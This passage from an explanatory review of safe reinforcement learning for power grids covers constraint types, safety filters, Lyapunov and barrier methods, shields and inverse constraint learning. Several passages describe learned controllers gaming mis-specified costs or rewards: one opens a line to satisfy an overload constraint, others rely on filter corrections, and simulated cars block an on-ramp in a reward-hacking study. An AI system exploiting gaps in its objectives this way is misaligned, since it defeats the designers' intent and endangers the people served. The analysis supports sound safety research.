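| Probability of harm | $\mathbb{P}(\text{the system is unsafe at any step}) \le p$ |
| Worst cases | Average of $C$ over the worst 10% of episodes $\le d$ |
| Every moment | $\mathbb{P}(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every step $t$ |

The next table applies them to the three controllers, counting a day as harmful if its cost is above 5.

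| Pattern of harm | Average per day | Chance of a harmful day | Average over worst 10% of days | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit every day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 units once in 30 days | 1 | 3.3% | 10 | 30 |
| 300 units once in 300 days | 1 | 0.33% | 10 | 300 |

A 1% limit on the chance of a harmful day rules out the 30-unit event but allows the 300-unit event, because the limit doesn't account for how severe the harm is. This kind of limit suits requirements for which all violations are about equally bad, such as avoiding collisions.

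The measure of the worst cases is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A CVaR limit of 5 would reject both patterns with large events. But CVaR is still an average, only over fewer days, so it can allow a disaster that is rare enough. An event of 5,000 units once in 10,000 days would just meet the limit.

Designers also have to check how their software defines the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses $\alpha$ for the share of episodes that count as the worst, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it for the share that don't. Under the first definition, a designer who set $\alpha$ to 95%, meaning to limit the average over the worst 5% of episodes, would instead limit the average over the worst 95%, which is barely stricter than limiting the ordinary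 average.

Probability limits are hard to train on directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Wachi and colleagues explain that this is safe because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of such steps. But the replacement limit can be much too strict. Suppose a controller acts in five-minute steps and is unsafe for one hour every 100 days. The chance that a given day includes an unsafe step is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps per day is 0.12. To guarantee a 1% chance by this method, the designer would have to limit the expected number to 0.01 per day. The controller exceeds that limit twelvefold, even though it meets the 1% limit.

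According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, most constraints on a power grid must hold at every instant, although brief overloads of some lines can be acceptable. The review also says that penalties and Lagrangian methods encourage a controller to satisfy its constraints but can't guarantee that it will. Guaranteeing this at every moment usually requires an additional mechanism, such as a safety filter that checks each action.

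No controller can prevent every generator failure, so "no outages" would be an impossible constraint. N-1 security avoids this problem because it concerns the state of the grid before anything fails. An engineer can calculate at every step whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component, so the controller can learn from violations in ordinary operation instead of from rare disasters. For the two generators, the constraint is that losing either one would cause no shortfall.

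### When the cost measures the wrong thing

A designer can know the requirement and choose the right kind of limit, but still measure violations in a way that ignores their severity. For example, suppose voltage should stay within 5% of nominal, and a controller is trained to limit the number of buses outside that band. Letting one bus rise 20% above nominal counts as 1, while letting three buses rise 6% above counts as 3. Training will favour the first, even though it is far more likely to damage equipment. Both constraints in the benchmark of Marchesini and colleagues count violations this way, so an overload of 1% counts the same as one of 80%.

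One alternative penalty in the power systems review adds up how far each bus is outside the band. The penalty is then 0.15 for the single bus and 0.03 for the three together, so the more serious violation gets the larger penalty. But with 16 buses at 6% above nominal, the total is 0.16, and the controller would again leave the single bus far outside the band instead. If damage rises steeply with voltage, the designer may need a separate limit for each bus.

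The benchmark's overload cost also appears to leave a gap, because it includes lines that the simulator disconnects to prevent damage but not lines that the agent opens itself. The ordinary reward has a fixed penalty for disconnected lines, but only in tasks without constraints. An agent in a constrained task could therefore clear an overload by opening the line, without a direct penalty. The agent might leave a town dependent on a single line and still satisfy the constraint.

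Reserve is also easy to measure badly. Suppose the designer of the two-generator controller requires at least 50 MW of spare capacity at all times. The generators can supply 200 MW together and demand is 100 MW, so there are always 100 MW to spare, however they share the load. The controller can still put the whole load on A, as it did before the designer added the requirement, without violating the constraint. If A fails, B can reach at most 50 MW in ten minutes, which leaves half the demand unmet. The requirement has to be based on how much power the surviving generator can deliver in time.

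## Limiting what the controller can do

Designers can restrict the controller itself instead of relying on penalties or cumulative cost limits. They can give it a form that keeps the grid stable whatever parameters it learns, or they can put a safety filter between the controller and the equipment to change any action that would violate a stated condition.

### Stability by construction

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, much like stored energy. The number is zero at the state the system should return to and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling whenever the system is away from that state, the system returns to it after any deviation. An engineer who finds such a function has proved the system stable without simulating every disturbance.

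The one-node frequency example shows how this restricts a neural network. Suppose the controller acts every 0.01 seconds and withdraws power $g(\omega)$ when the frequency deviation is $\omega$, so that

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t - \frac{0.01}{m}\,g(\omega_t).$$

The Lyapunov function $V = \omega^2$ decreases at every step exactly when $0 < g(\omega)/\omega < 200m$. At an inertia of 0.2 seconds, the response must therefore lie between zero and a line with a slope of 40. The network can learn any response within these bounds, such as a weak response to small deviations and a stronger one to large deviations, and training can search for the one that performs best on the control objective. The fixed gain of 50 that made the frequency oscillate is above the upper bound.

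Proofs in continuous time give only the lower half of this condition. Feng and colleagues explain that a neural controller keeps a lossless network stable near its operating point if its response opposes the deviation and grows with it. They add that the neural controllers in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* cut control costs by 30% and recovery time by a third compared with a linear rule. But a response with a slope of 50 also meets this stability requirement, even though it overshoots.

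To keep the grid stable while inertia switches between levels, Srivastava and colleagues require a single function $V = x^\top P x$ to fall at every inertia level $q$. With the control rule $u = Kx$, this means

$$(A_q+B_qK)^\top P + P(A_q+B_qK) \prec 0 \quad\text{for every } q,$$

where $\prec 0$ means that the matrix has only negative eigenvalues. They make this a constraint in the least-squares fit itself. They also prove that a stabilising controller exists in which each node uses only its own angle and frequency. The earlier four-measurement controller therefore probably failed because it lacked frequency measurements, not because it had too few measurements overall.

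Feng and colleagues add a neural network to a linear rule of this kind. The control action is $u = Kx + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the network's correction, and the Lyapunov function changes at the rate

$$\dot V = \dot V_K + 2x^\top P B_q\,\xi.$$

Here $\dot V_K$ is the rate of change of $V$ under the linear rule alone, which is always negative away from the target state. If the proposed correction would stop $V$ from falling, the controller replaces it with the closest one that keeps $V$ falling. The tests covered 100 one-second scenarios on the twelve-bus network, with nine inertia levels and a control action every millisecond.

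| Controller in the study of Feng and colleagues | Settling time (ms) | Overshoot (Hz) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stabilising linear rule found | 555 | 0.269 | 4,497.4 |
| Linear rule tuned for performance | 605 | 0.083 | 244.7 |
| Linear rule with neural correction | 148 | 0.096 | 107.1 |
| Optimum with future inertia known | 123 | 0.097 | 99.0 |

The neural correction reduced the cost of the tuned linear rule by 56%, to within about 8% of the optimum. The rule in the first row is provably stable in the model, but its cost is 45 times the optimum, so stability alone does not guarantee a low cost.

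The check on the correction depends on the current inertia, which a second neural network estimates. That network identifies the correct level 90.64% of the time, and the proof doesn't cover the remaining cases. Checking the correction at both extremes of inertia, 0.5 and 9 seconds, may make the estimate unnecessary, though it would presumably reduce performance somewhat. If all nodes have the same inertia $m$, as in the experiment, $\dot V$ is a linear function of $1/m$, so a correction that passes at both extremes also passes at every level in between.

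Limits on power weaken the guarantee further. The proof relies on being able to set the correction to zero, but the linear rule that remains may require more power than an inverter can supply. When Feng and colleagues capped each node's power, the controller still worked in simulation, but its cost rose to about 33% above the optimum under the same cap. The guarantee also holds only locally when the model includes the grid's nonlinear behaviour.

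Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, constrain the network's weights to satisfy the stability condition. Their controller makes wind turbines on a small diesel-wind grid release energy from their spinning rotors when frequency drops. The network's activation functions are nonlinear, but their outputs stay within known bounds. The output of tanh, for example, always lies between zero and its input. The researchers use these bounds to write a matrix inequality that makes $x^\top P x$ fall at every time step, and they train the network under that constraint.

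This guarantee applies to a linear model with four variables. The frequency limits affect the network only through the examples it copies, which an optimiser computed for sampled disturbances. Kamal and colleagues write in their abstract that deviations always stay within the safety bounds, but in their list of contributions they make the weaker claim that deviations stay "close to predefined safety limits" when several machines interact.

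### A speed limit near the boundary

A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows $h$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose the upward frequency deviation $x$ must stay below 0.5 Hz. With $h = 0.5 - x$, one possible rule is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \le 0.5 - x \quad\text{(in Hz per second)}.$$

At $x = 0.4$, the frequency may rise by at most 0.1 Hz per second. Even if it always rises as fast as the rule permits, the deviation is about 0.463 Hz after one second and 0.495 Hz after three, but never reaches 0.5 Hz.

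To apply the rule, the filter must convert a rate of change of frequency into power. On a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 2 seconds, a rise of 0.1 Hz per second corresponds to a surplus of 0.8% of rated power. If the learned controller proposes an action that would leave a surplus of 3%, the filter reduces the battery's injection by 2.2% of rated power. It allows an action that would leave a surplus of 0.5%.

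The frequency deviation can exceed the limit if the filter uses the wrong inertia. If the filter is set for 5 seconds when the true value is 2, it permits a surplus of 2%, and the frequency rises at 0.25 Hz per second. An action held for half a second then takes the deviation from 0.4 to 0.525 Hz. An unmeasured surplus of 1% can also cause the deviation to exceed the limit, even when the inertia is correct. The frequency is still rising at 0.125 Hz per second when it reaches the limit, and the deviation can settle as high as 0.625 Hz.

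*Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control* (Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur, 2025) applies a barrier to the central system that adjusts generators every few seconds to restore frequency and keep power flows between regions on schedule. The barrier is $B = -\log\frac{h}{1+h}$, with $h = F^2 - f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency deviation predicted half a second ahead and $F$ is 0.4 Hz. It grows without limit as the predicted deviation approaches 0.4 Hz, the edge of the safe region, and the filter requires $\dot B \le 1/B$. Under this condition, the predicted deviation can grow by at most about 0.15 Hz per second at 0.2 Hz, 0.046 at 0.3 Hz and 0.002 at 0.39 Hz.

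Researchers trained a controller on a linear model of two connected regions, each with a thermal and a hydro generator, and used a filter to block unsafe actions. A blocked action ended the training episode and carried a penalty of 200 points, while a safety violation would have carried a penalty of 100,000. The filter blocked actions in a few early episodes, and no violation occurred in about 1,000 episodes. In a separate test, the filter kept the frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal despite a deliberately wrong command that would have pushed it past that limit.

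These results don't show that the filter would work on a real grid, and Mohamed and colleagues leave nonlinear behaviour and larger systems to future work. The learned controller acts every two seconds, but the filter predicts only half a second ahead, so a slow generator might still be changing its output after that. The published formula for the barrier's rate of change also omits load, although the grid model includes it. If the omission isn't just shorthand, this filter has the same weakness as the one that missed the 1% surplus.

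Barriers can also work alongside a Lyapunov condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yuan, Zhao and Cortés, 2022) trains controllers that stay inactive while frequency is within an inner band. Outside that band, a limit on each controller's power tightens as frequency approaches an outer boundary, where the controller can no longer push frequency further out.

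To ensure stability, Yuan and colleagues let buses share a budget, so that one bus can exceed its share if others compensate. This gives training more controllers to choose from than making every bus satisfy its own condition. They report that simulations of a 39-bus network confirmed both guarantees and showed significantly better performance. However, the limits depend on the uncontrolled power at each bus, so the controllers need that value.

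### States from which the controller can stay safe

A filter can't help in a state where no available action is safe, so it has to keep the system out of such states. A robust controlled-invariant set is a set of states in which the controller can keep the system indefinitely, whatever disturbances occur within stated bounds.

Suppose frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal, and that at each step a disturbance can move it by up to 0.1 Hz and the controller by up to 0.15 Hz. The whole band is then invariant, meaning that the controller can keep the frequency inside it from any starting point in the band. At 0.45 Hz above nominal, the controller must lower the frequency by between 0.05 and 0.15 Hz, because a smaller correction could let the next disturbance push it past the limit. If disturbances could reach 0.2 Hz, no invariant set would exist within the band. Even with the controller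 correcting as strongly as it could, repeated worst-case disturbances would move the frequency 0.05 Hz further from nominal at each step and take it past the limit in 11 steps.

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) calculate a set of this kind for a nine-bus grid, together with a linear controller that keeps the grid inside it. A neural network then picks a point in a fixed box whose centre corresponds to the linear controller's action, and a formula stretches or shrinks the box to fit the actions that are safe at that moment. Every output of the network therefore becomes a safe action, and the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem each time it acts.

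The learned controller had a lower operating cost than the linear one and always kept angle deviations within the 0.1-radian limit, even during training. Tabas and Zhang also trained a network with a penalty for exceeding this limit. It stayed within the limit by the end of training but exceeded it again in a test with new disturbances.

The invariant set can allow for errors in the model if the disturbance bounds are wide enough, but wider bounds leave fewer safe actions. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the network's layout to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover the loss of a line, which is what N-1 security concerns.

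### Preparing for separation from the main grid

Lyapunov methods are not particularly suitable for economic dispatch, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. This is probably because a scheduler has no single state to return to. It needs enough energy and spare capacity for whatever may happen next.

In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) build one contingency, the loss of the grid connection, into a safety filter. Their test system is a household with solar panels, two batteries and a connection to the main grid. At every moment, the household must be able to run for an hour without the grid.

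Backward reachability finds the battery charges that make this possible:

1. Start at the end of the hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable.
2. Find every charge one minute earlier from which the batteries could meet the forecast demand and finish at an acceptable charge.
3. Discard any charge outside the batteries' limits.
4. Repeat until 60 minutes have been covered.

The order of surpluses and shortages affects how much charge the battery can safely start with. Suppose a loss-free battery can hold between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh, and the solar panels produce 2 kWh more than the household uses in the first half hour and 2 kWh less in the second. The net change over the hour is zero, but the battery must start with at most 4.54 kWh or it will exceed its upper limit. If the shortage comes first, it must start with at least 2.34 kWh. The backward calculation finds both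 limits.

During normal operation, the filter replaces any action that would leave the safe range with the closest action that stays within it. Eichelbeck and colleagues compared the filtered controller with one trained with a penalty proportional to each violation of the islanding requirement. They also ran the filtered controller with its islanding check switched off. The table covers 50 simulated days.

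| Controller in the study of Eichelbeck and colleagues | Average daily cost | Largest energy shortfall (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Islanding filter on | 122.69 | 0.00 |
| Same controller, islanding filter off | 121.39 | 0.40 |
| Trained with penalty only | 114.34 | 0.67 |

Being ready for separation raised costs by about 7%. The slowest calculation took 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that acts once a minute.

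The guarantee covers energy shortages during a separation of up to one hour, and it depends on the forecast bounds. The calculation uses the lowest forecast of generation minus demand, which guards against running out of energy but not against having too much. The reported shortfalls don't measure overflow either. The model also leaves out voltage, frequency and line losses, so the household could have enough energy for the hour and still lose power in the first seconds after separation.

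### A shield for switching decisions

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) applies a filter, called a shield, to controllers that change a transmission grid's topology. A learned policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield blocks the action. In the hierarchical version, the learned policy picks a general goal for the topology and a lower layer carries it out.

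Malik trained the controllers on a small grid, tested them there with forced line outages, and then tested them on a larger grid without retraining. Line loading in the table is a multiple of the line's limit.

| Test in Malik's study | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with outages, policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid with outages, shielded policy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
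| Small grid with outages, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid, shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid, hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid, hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped the ordinary policy survive outages on the small grid three times as long. The average peak was still 14% above the limit, even though Malik describes the limits as hard invariants. The outage itself probably overloaded lines that the shield had no action to relieve, since blocking a harmful action doesn't remove an existing overload.

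The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield blocked only one action every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The outage test didn't include the hierarchical policy without a shield, so it can't separate the policy's effect from the shield's. On the larger grid, every version survived and the ordinary policy did almost as well as the full system.

It is also unclear which shield produced these results. In the main text, Malik sets the loading limit at 1.0 and replaces a blocked action with a similar safe one. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98 and the shield responds to a blocked action by doing nothing. The paper still contains placeholder text about its figures, so these numbers deserve some caution.

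The shield would also approve the switching action that left a town dependent on one line, because the action looks like an improvement one step ahead. To protect N-1 security, the shield would also have to simulate the loss of each remaining line. The larger grid has 59 lines according to Malik, so this would take nearly 60 extra simulations for every proposed action.

### When one guarantee uses up another

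Even a filter that works perfectly can cause a negative side effect if its condition is incomplete. For example, suppose the 10 MW battery that stores 10 MWh and loses 5% of its energy on discharge starts half full. A frequency filter forces it to inject 4 MW for an hour to keep frequency within limits, which leaves 0.8 MWh. If a generator then trips, the battery can deliver full power for only about four and a half minutes, but replacement generation takes 15 minutes to start.

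Adding a second filter that keeps 2.6 MWh in reserve doesn't solve the problem, because after about 34 minutes the frequency filter still requires 4 MW and the reserve filter permits none. The software then has to break one of the two requirements, and the designer may never have decided which.

Avoiding the conflict requires considering the two requirements together, from an early enough point. Replacement generation takes 15 minutes to arrive, and the battery uses about 1.1 MWh in that time. The controller must therefore call for that generation when the charge falls to about 3.7 MWh, which happens after 19 minutes. If the grid has no other generation available, the operator can learn this from the calculation before deployment, and will need more equipment or a weaker requirement.

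Optimisation also makes errors in a filter more serious. If the filter's model is slightly wrong, a human operator who keeps some distance from the limit may never notice, but a cost-minimising controller that stays at the limit will be exposed to the error all the time.

### Learning to rely on corrections

A filter can also remove the incentive to learn safe behaviour. Suppose it caps a battery's injection at 4 MW. Proposals of 5 MW and 10 MW then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the smaller one. If the filter later fails, the battery may inject 10 MW.

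To discourage this, Eichelbeck and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows with the difference between the proposed action and the one the filter carried out. This seems to have worked only partly. With the islanding filter off, the controller's largest shortfall was 0.40 kWh, which is still a violation but smaller than the 0.67 kWh of the controller trained with a penalty alone. The comparison covers one household, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

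Mohamed and colleagues end the episode after a blocked action, which gives the controller a strong incentive to avoid triggering the filter. But the controller then gets no training on what happens after a correction. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that, in operation, the filter could adjust the action or hand over to an already validated controller. If it adjusts the action, the learned controller has to continue from situations where its training episodes always ended.

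In Tabas and Zhang's design, the controller doesn't work without the filter, because the network outputs only a position in a box, which the filter's formula must convert into a power setting. In the household experiment, removing the filter leaves a controller that still works but is less safe.

Operators should therefore test a learned controller with its filter switched off, at least in simulation, and decide what takes over if the filter fails. They should also record how often the filter intervenes once the controller is in service. A rising count can be an early sign that the grid has changed since training. A low count is weaker evidence of safety, because the count will also be low if the filter assumes too much inertia and lets through actions it should have blocked.

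## Learning missing requirements from people

A safety filter enforces only the conditions that someone has stated, but operators sometimes follow requirements that aren't in any manual. Hazard analysis can identify such a requirement if the experts think to mention it. Otherwise, a designer can try to infer it from what operators do, or ask people to judge what a trained controller does.

### Working out why an operator pays more

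Suppose the operator of the two-generator grid never runs the cheap generator A above 50 MW. When demand is 100 MW, this costs 1,500 an hour more than running A alone. A designer who knows the fuel prices can see the extra cost and ask what constraint would make the operator's choice the best one available.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates that question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop with two steps:

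1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the constraints inferred so far. In the first round there are none.
2. Compare the policy with the expert's records, and infer a constraint that forbids what the policy does and the expert never does.

The loop ends when the trained policy reproduces the expert's behaviour. In the version that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, the second step looks for the cost function

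$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; \big[J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_E)\big],$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_E$ is the expert's.

On the small grid, the first policy runs A at 100 MW. The operator never does this, so the algorithm forbids outputs close to 100 MW. The next policy uses the cheapest schedule still allowed, perhaps 90 MW from A at a cost of 2,300, and the algorithm forbids that too. This repeats until the policy runs A at 50 MW, which matches the records.

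All this depends on knowing the reward. If A wore out quickly above half load, the operator might just be saving on repairs. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. The same records cannot fully determine the reward, because *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an active constraint hides part of it. For example, the operator's records would look the same whether each megawatt-hour moved to A saved 30 or 300.

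### Habit, local rule or safety requirement

Even with known prices, the 50 MW limit has at least three possible explanations. It could be the safety requirement that B be able to replace A's output within ten minutes. It could be a local rule, such as a cooling-water permit that caps A's output. Or it could be a habit left over from a fault that engineers repaired years ago. As long as demand stays at or below 100 MW and the equipment stays the same, all three produce identical records, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the records alone.

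The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose B ages and can add only 30 MW in ten minutes. At a demand of 80 MW, the safety requirement now limits A to 30 MW. A controller that learned a fixed limit of 50 MW will run A at 50 and B at 30, and if A fails, supply will be 20 MW short. A designer could check for this in advance by slowing B down in a training simulator and watching whether the operator changes A's output. The designer could also ask the operator.

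If the limit is only a habit, the algorithm turns it into a constraint and the grid keeps paying an unnecessary 1,500 an hour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raises this problem, hypothesizing that its method would respond to suboptimal demonstrations by learning constraints that make them look optimal.

The preference for the smallest set of constraints causes the opposite error. In the operator's records B never exceeds 50 MW either, which lets A replace B if B fails. But B is the expensive generator, so a cost-minimising policy would never run it above 50 MW even without a limit. The algorithm therefore infers a limit on A and none on B, which is only half of N-1 security. If fuel prices later reverse, the controller will run B at 100 MW and A at zero, with cover for only half of B's output.

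Records from periods with different prices would help, because the second limit would show up on days when B was cheaper. The 2025 work on control barrier functions similarly infers one constraint from several tasks with different rewards.

### What three recent methods assume about the experts

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from expert demonstrations instead of a written constraint. It trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The controller receives mostly the ordinary reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the controller from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated one, so a shortcut through unfamiliar states should not look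 better than what the experts did. Actions that lead back to familiar states can still receive high values.

People controlled simulated robots from a keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The table shows average reward followed by average safety cost. VICRL is an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint.

| Task in the study of Papadopoulos and Vouros | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
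|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL, which learns from human demonstrations, reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with the same algorithm without constraints. But it did not learn to behave as well as the demonstrators, who had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks.

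SafeQIL assumes that every demonstration is safe and that unfamiliar states are probably dangerous. Because of the second assumption, it would penalise even a sound response to a power grid outage if the demonstrations contained nothing like it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, replace demonstrations with comparisons. An annotator looks at two trajectories, picks the preferable one, and labels each as safe or unsafe. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which here gives the probability of preferring trajectory 1 as

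$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,C(\tau_1)-C(\tau_2)}},$$

where $C$ is the learned cost, and a positive cost means unsafe.

Comparisons mainly reveal which outcomes are worse, but a constraint on average cost also depends on how much worse they are. Suppose nine days out of ten are safe, with a learned cost of −1 each, and there is a blackout on the tenth. Two models could both rank and label every day correctly but assign the blackout different costs. If the blackout's cost is 5, the average is −0.4 and the controller meets the constraint. If it is 10, the average is 0.1 and the controller violates it.

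Li and colleagues argue that true safety costs often have a long tail of very bad outcomes, which the standard model underestimates. They add a "dead zone" that pushes the learned cost of unsafe trajectories further above zero. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, their controller averaged a cost of 18.5, against 27.0 for the standard model, and earned nearly as much reward as a controller trained on the true cost. Its average cost was below the limit in all six robot tasks and both driving tasks.

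During training, the algorithm adjusts the size of the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share that annotators report. That share doesn't reflect how severe each violation is, so this correction may not transfer well to a grid. Li and colleagues also assume that human feedback contains no noise or inconsistencies.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs only safe demonstrations. The method first fits a model of how the system responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed action would have earned more reward, counting possible later rewards, the method treats it as evidence of a forbidden region, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen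 it. For the half-loaded generator, moving one megawatt from B to A saves 30 an hour, so the method would mark that move as unsafe.

In five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method whose training data included possibly unsafe behaviour. In one task, where a four-legged robot had part of its track closed off, violations fell from about 82 to 15 steps per thousand.

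The argument depends on how good the experts are, as a simpler experiment shows. Zhang and colleagues knew that the constraint was a wall and had to infer only its position, which was −3, from a single demonstration. They estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the four-legged robot. The second estimate would rule out safe ground, and they link the error to a demonstration that fitted the conditions for optimality less well. They also assume that the reward is known and that the learned model stays accurate close to the demonstrations. An operator with wasteful habits would routinely violate the first assumption.

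### Asking people about side effects

People can also give feedback on a controller's actions. With approval feedback, a person accepts or rejects an action. A correction also shows what the controller should have done, as when an operator overrides a battery's controller and sets a lower output. Liu and colleagues note that learning from interventions also works for systems that people cannot operate directly. With a severity rating, a person grades the harm, for example as none, mild or severe.

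Asking people to approve single actions works poorly when the harm depends on a sequence of actions. For example, a tap changer may wear out if it moves 288 times a day, even though one movement is harmless. If an operator rejects the 200th movement, the controller learns little unless its state includes a count of the earlier ones.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), a master's thesis, addresses such harms by collecting severity ratings for whole trajectories. An algorithm uses the ratings to fit a finite state controller, a small memory that moves between a few nodes as events occur and predicts a severity at the end. For the tap changer, the nodes might come to represent few, many and too many movements. A planner then tracks both the system's state and the current node. It maximises task performance, subject to limits on how often each severity may occur and on how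 much performance it may give up.

The two simulated test tasks were pushing a box without dirtying a rug and driving without splashing through too many puddles. For the box task, with 75 rated trajectories, an eight-node memory classified 91% of new trajectories correctly, compared with 67% for a four-node memory. The original policy caused severe harm in about 95% of runs. The planner found no solution when it was allowed to lose up to 15% of performance, but with a 20% limit it eliminated both mild and severe harm over 10,000 simulated runs.

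The task-first method of Saisubramanian and colleagues barely reduced the harm when it used a model of the harm learned from approval feedback. This result is little evidence about which kind of feedback is better, because the method also failed in a simpler test where it had a perfect model. One action, wrapping the box, would have protected the rug, but its loss exceeded the method's limit for each step.

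The memory counts only events that a designer has listed, such as driving through a puddle or passing pedestrians. If nobody lists tap movements, the memory will not count them, however many ratings people give. Srivastava also restricts the work to harms that are serious but not safety-critical, and warns that feedback can be biased or late.

### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

Learning everything from people wastes what the designer already knows. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$:

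$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which could be an existing controller. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the algorithm updates the correction $g$ to fit all the answers so far. Many corrections would fit, so two extra terms narrow the choice. One keeps $g$ small wherever the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. The other applies where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, and favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This suits rewards that are too high for some harmful behaviour, as the cost-only objective's reward is for running without cover.

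The experiments included the traffic simulator in which cars trained on average speed block the on-ramp. The repaired reward produced a policy that outperformed the reference policy, which imitated a few examples of human driving, so the correction did more than restore ordinary driving. After two updates, the method performed about as well as one that learned a reward from scratch, and its performance was more stable as it received more answers. Traffic was the only one of the study's four environments where the method never had a statistically significant lead over every rival method.

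A computer generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, because paying people for so many comparisons would have cost too much. The results therefore show that the algorithm can use good answers, but not that people would give them. The repair may also be incomplete, because with longer training on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually deteriorated in the insulin one.

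Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions including error-free judgements, a policy that has stopped changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference. This guarantee would be attractive for a grid if today's operators were the reference. But "good" is defined by the preferences people express, so the guarantee would not protect reserve if the judges never noticed that reserve was missing.

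### Emergencies, late feedback and invisible effects

Experts rarely demonstrate emergencies. If generator A fails once every 1,000 hours, a year of records contains about nine failures, and perhaps none of them at peak demand. The records can still show requirements about preparation, because an operator who keeps spare capacity does so every afternoon, whether or not anything fails. They show less about how to respond to a failure. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) presents a method that learns from bad past decisions as well as good ones, which would let a designer use records of incidents. Operators can also rehearse emergencies in a simulator, but neither approach covers an emergency that nobody has experienced or imagined.

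Another objection is that feedback on harm comes either after the harm or from a simulator that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for unsafe data, though they still rely on a learned model. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, avoid asking people by using an algorithm that simulates a proposed action and then searches for a way back to the previous state. If it finds none, it rejects the action. In a test with 300,000 random trajectories of a simulated robot among obstacles, the algorithm never classified an unsafe state as safe. But it rejected many safe actions, disagreeing with the true answer about 264,000 times at its stricter setting and 28,000 times at the looser one.

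This works when nothing can recover from an unsafe state, as Pflueger and Everett assume, but lost reserve can be restored. A controller that has moved all the load to A can move half of it back within ten minutes, so the algorithm would approve moving it all to A, even though the harm becomes irreversible when A later fails.

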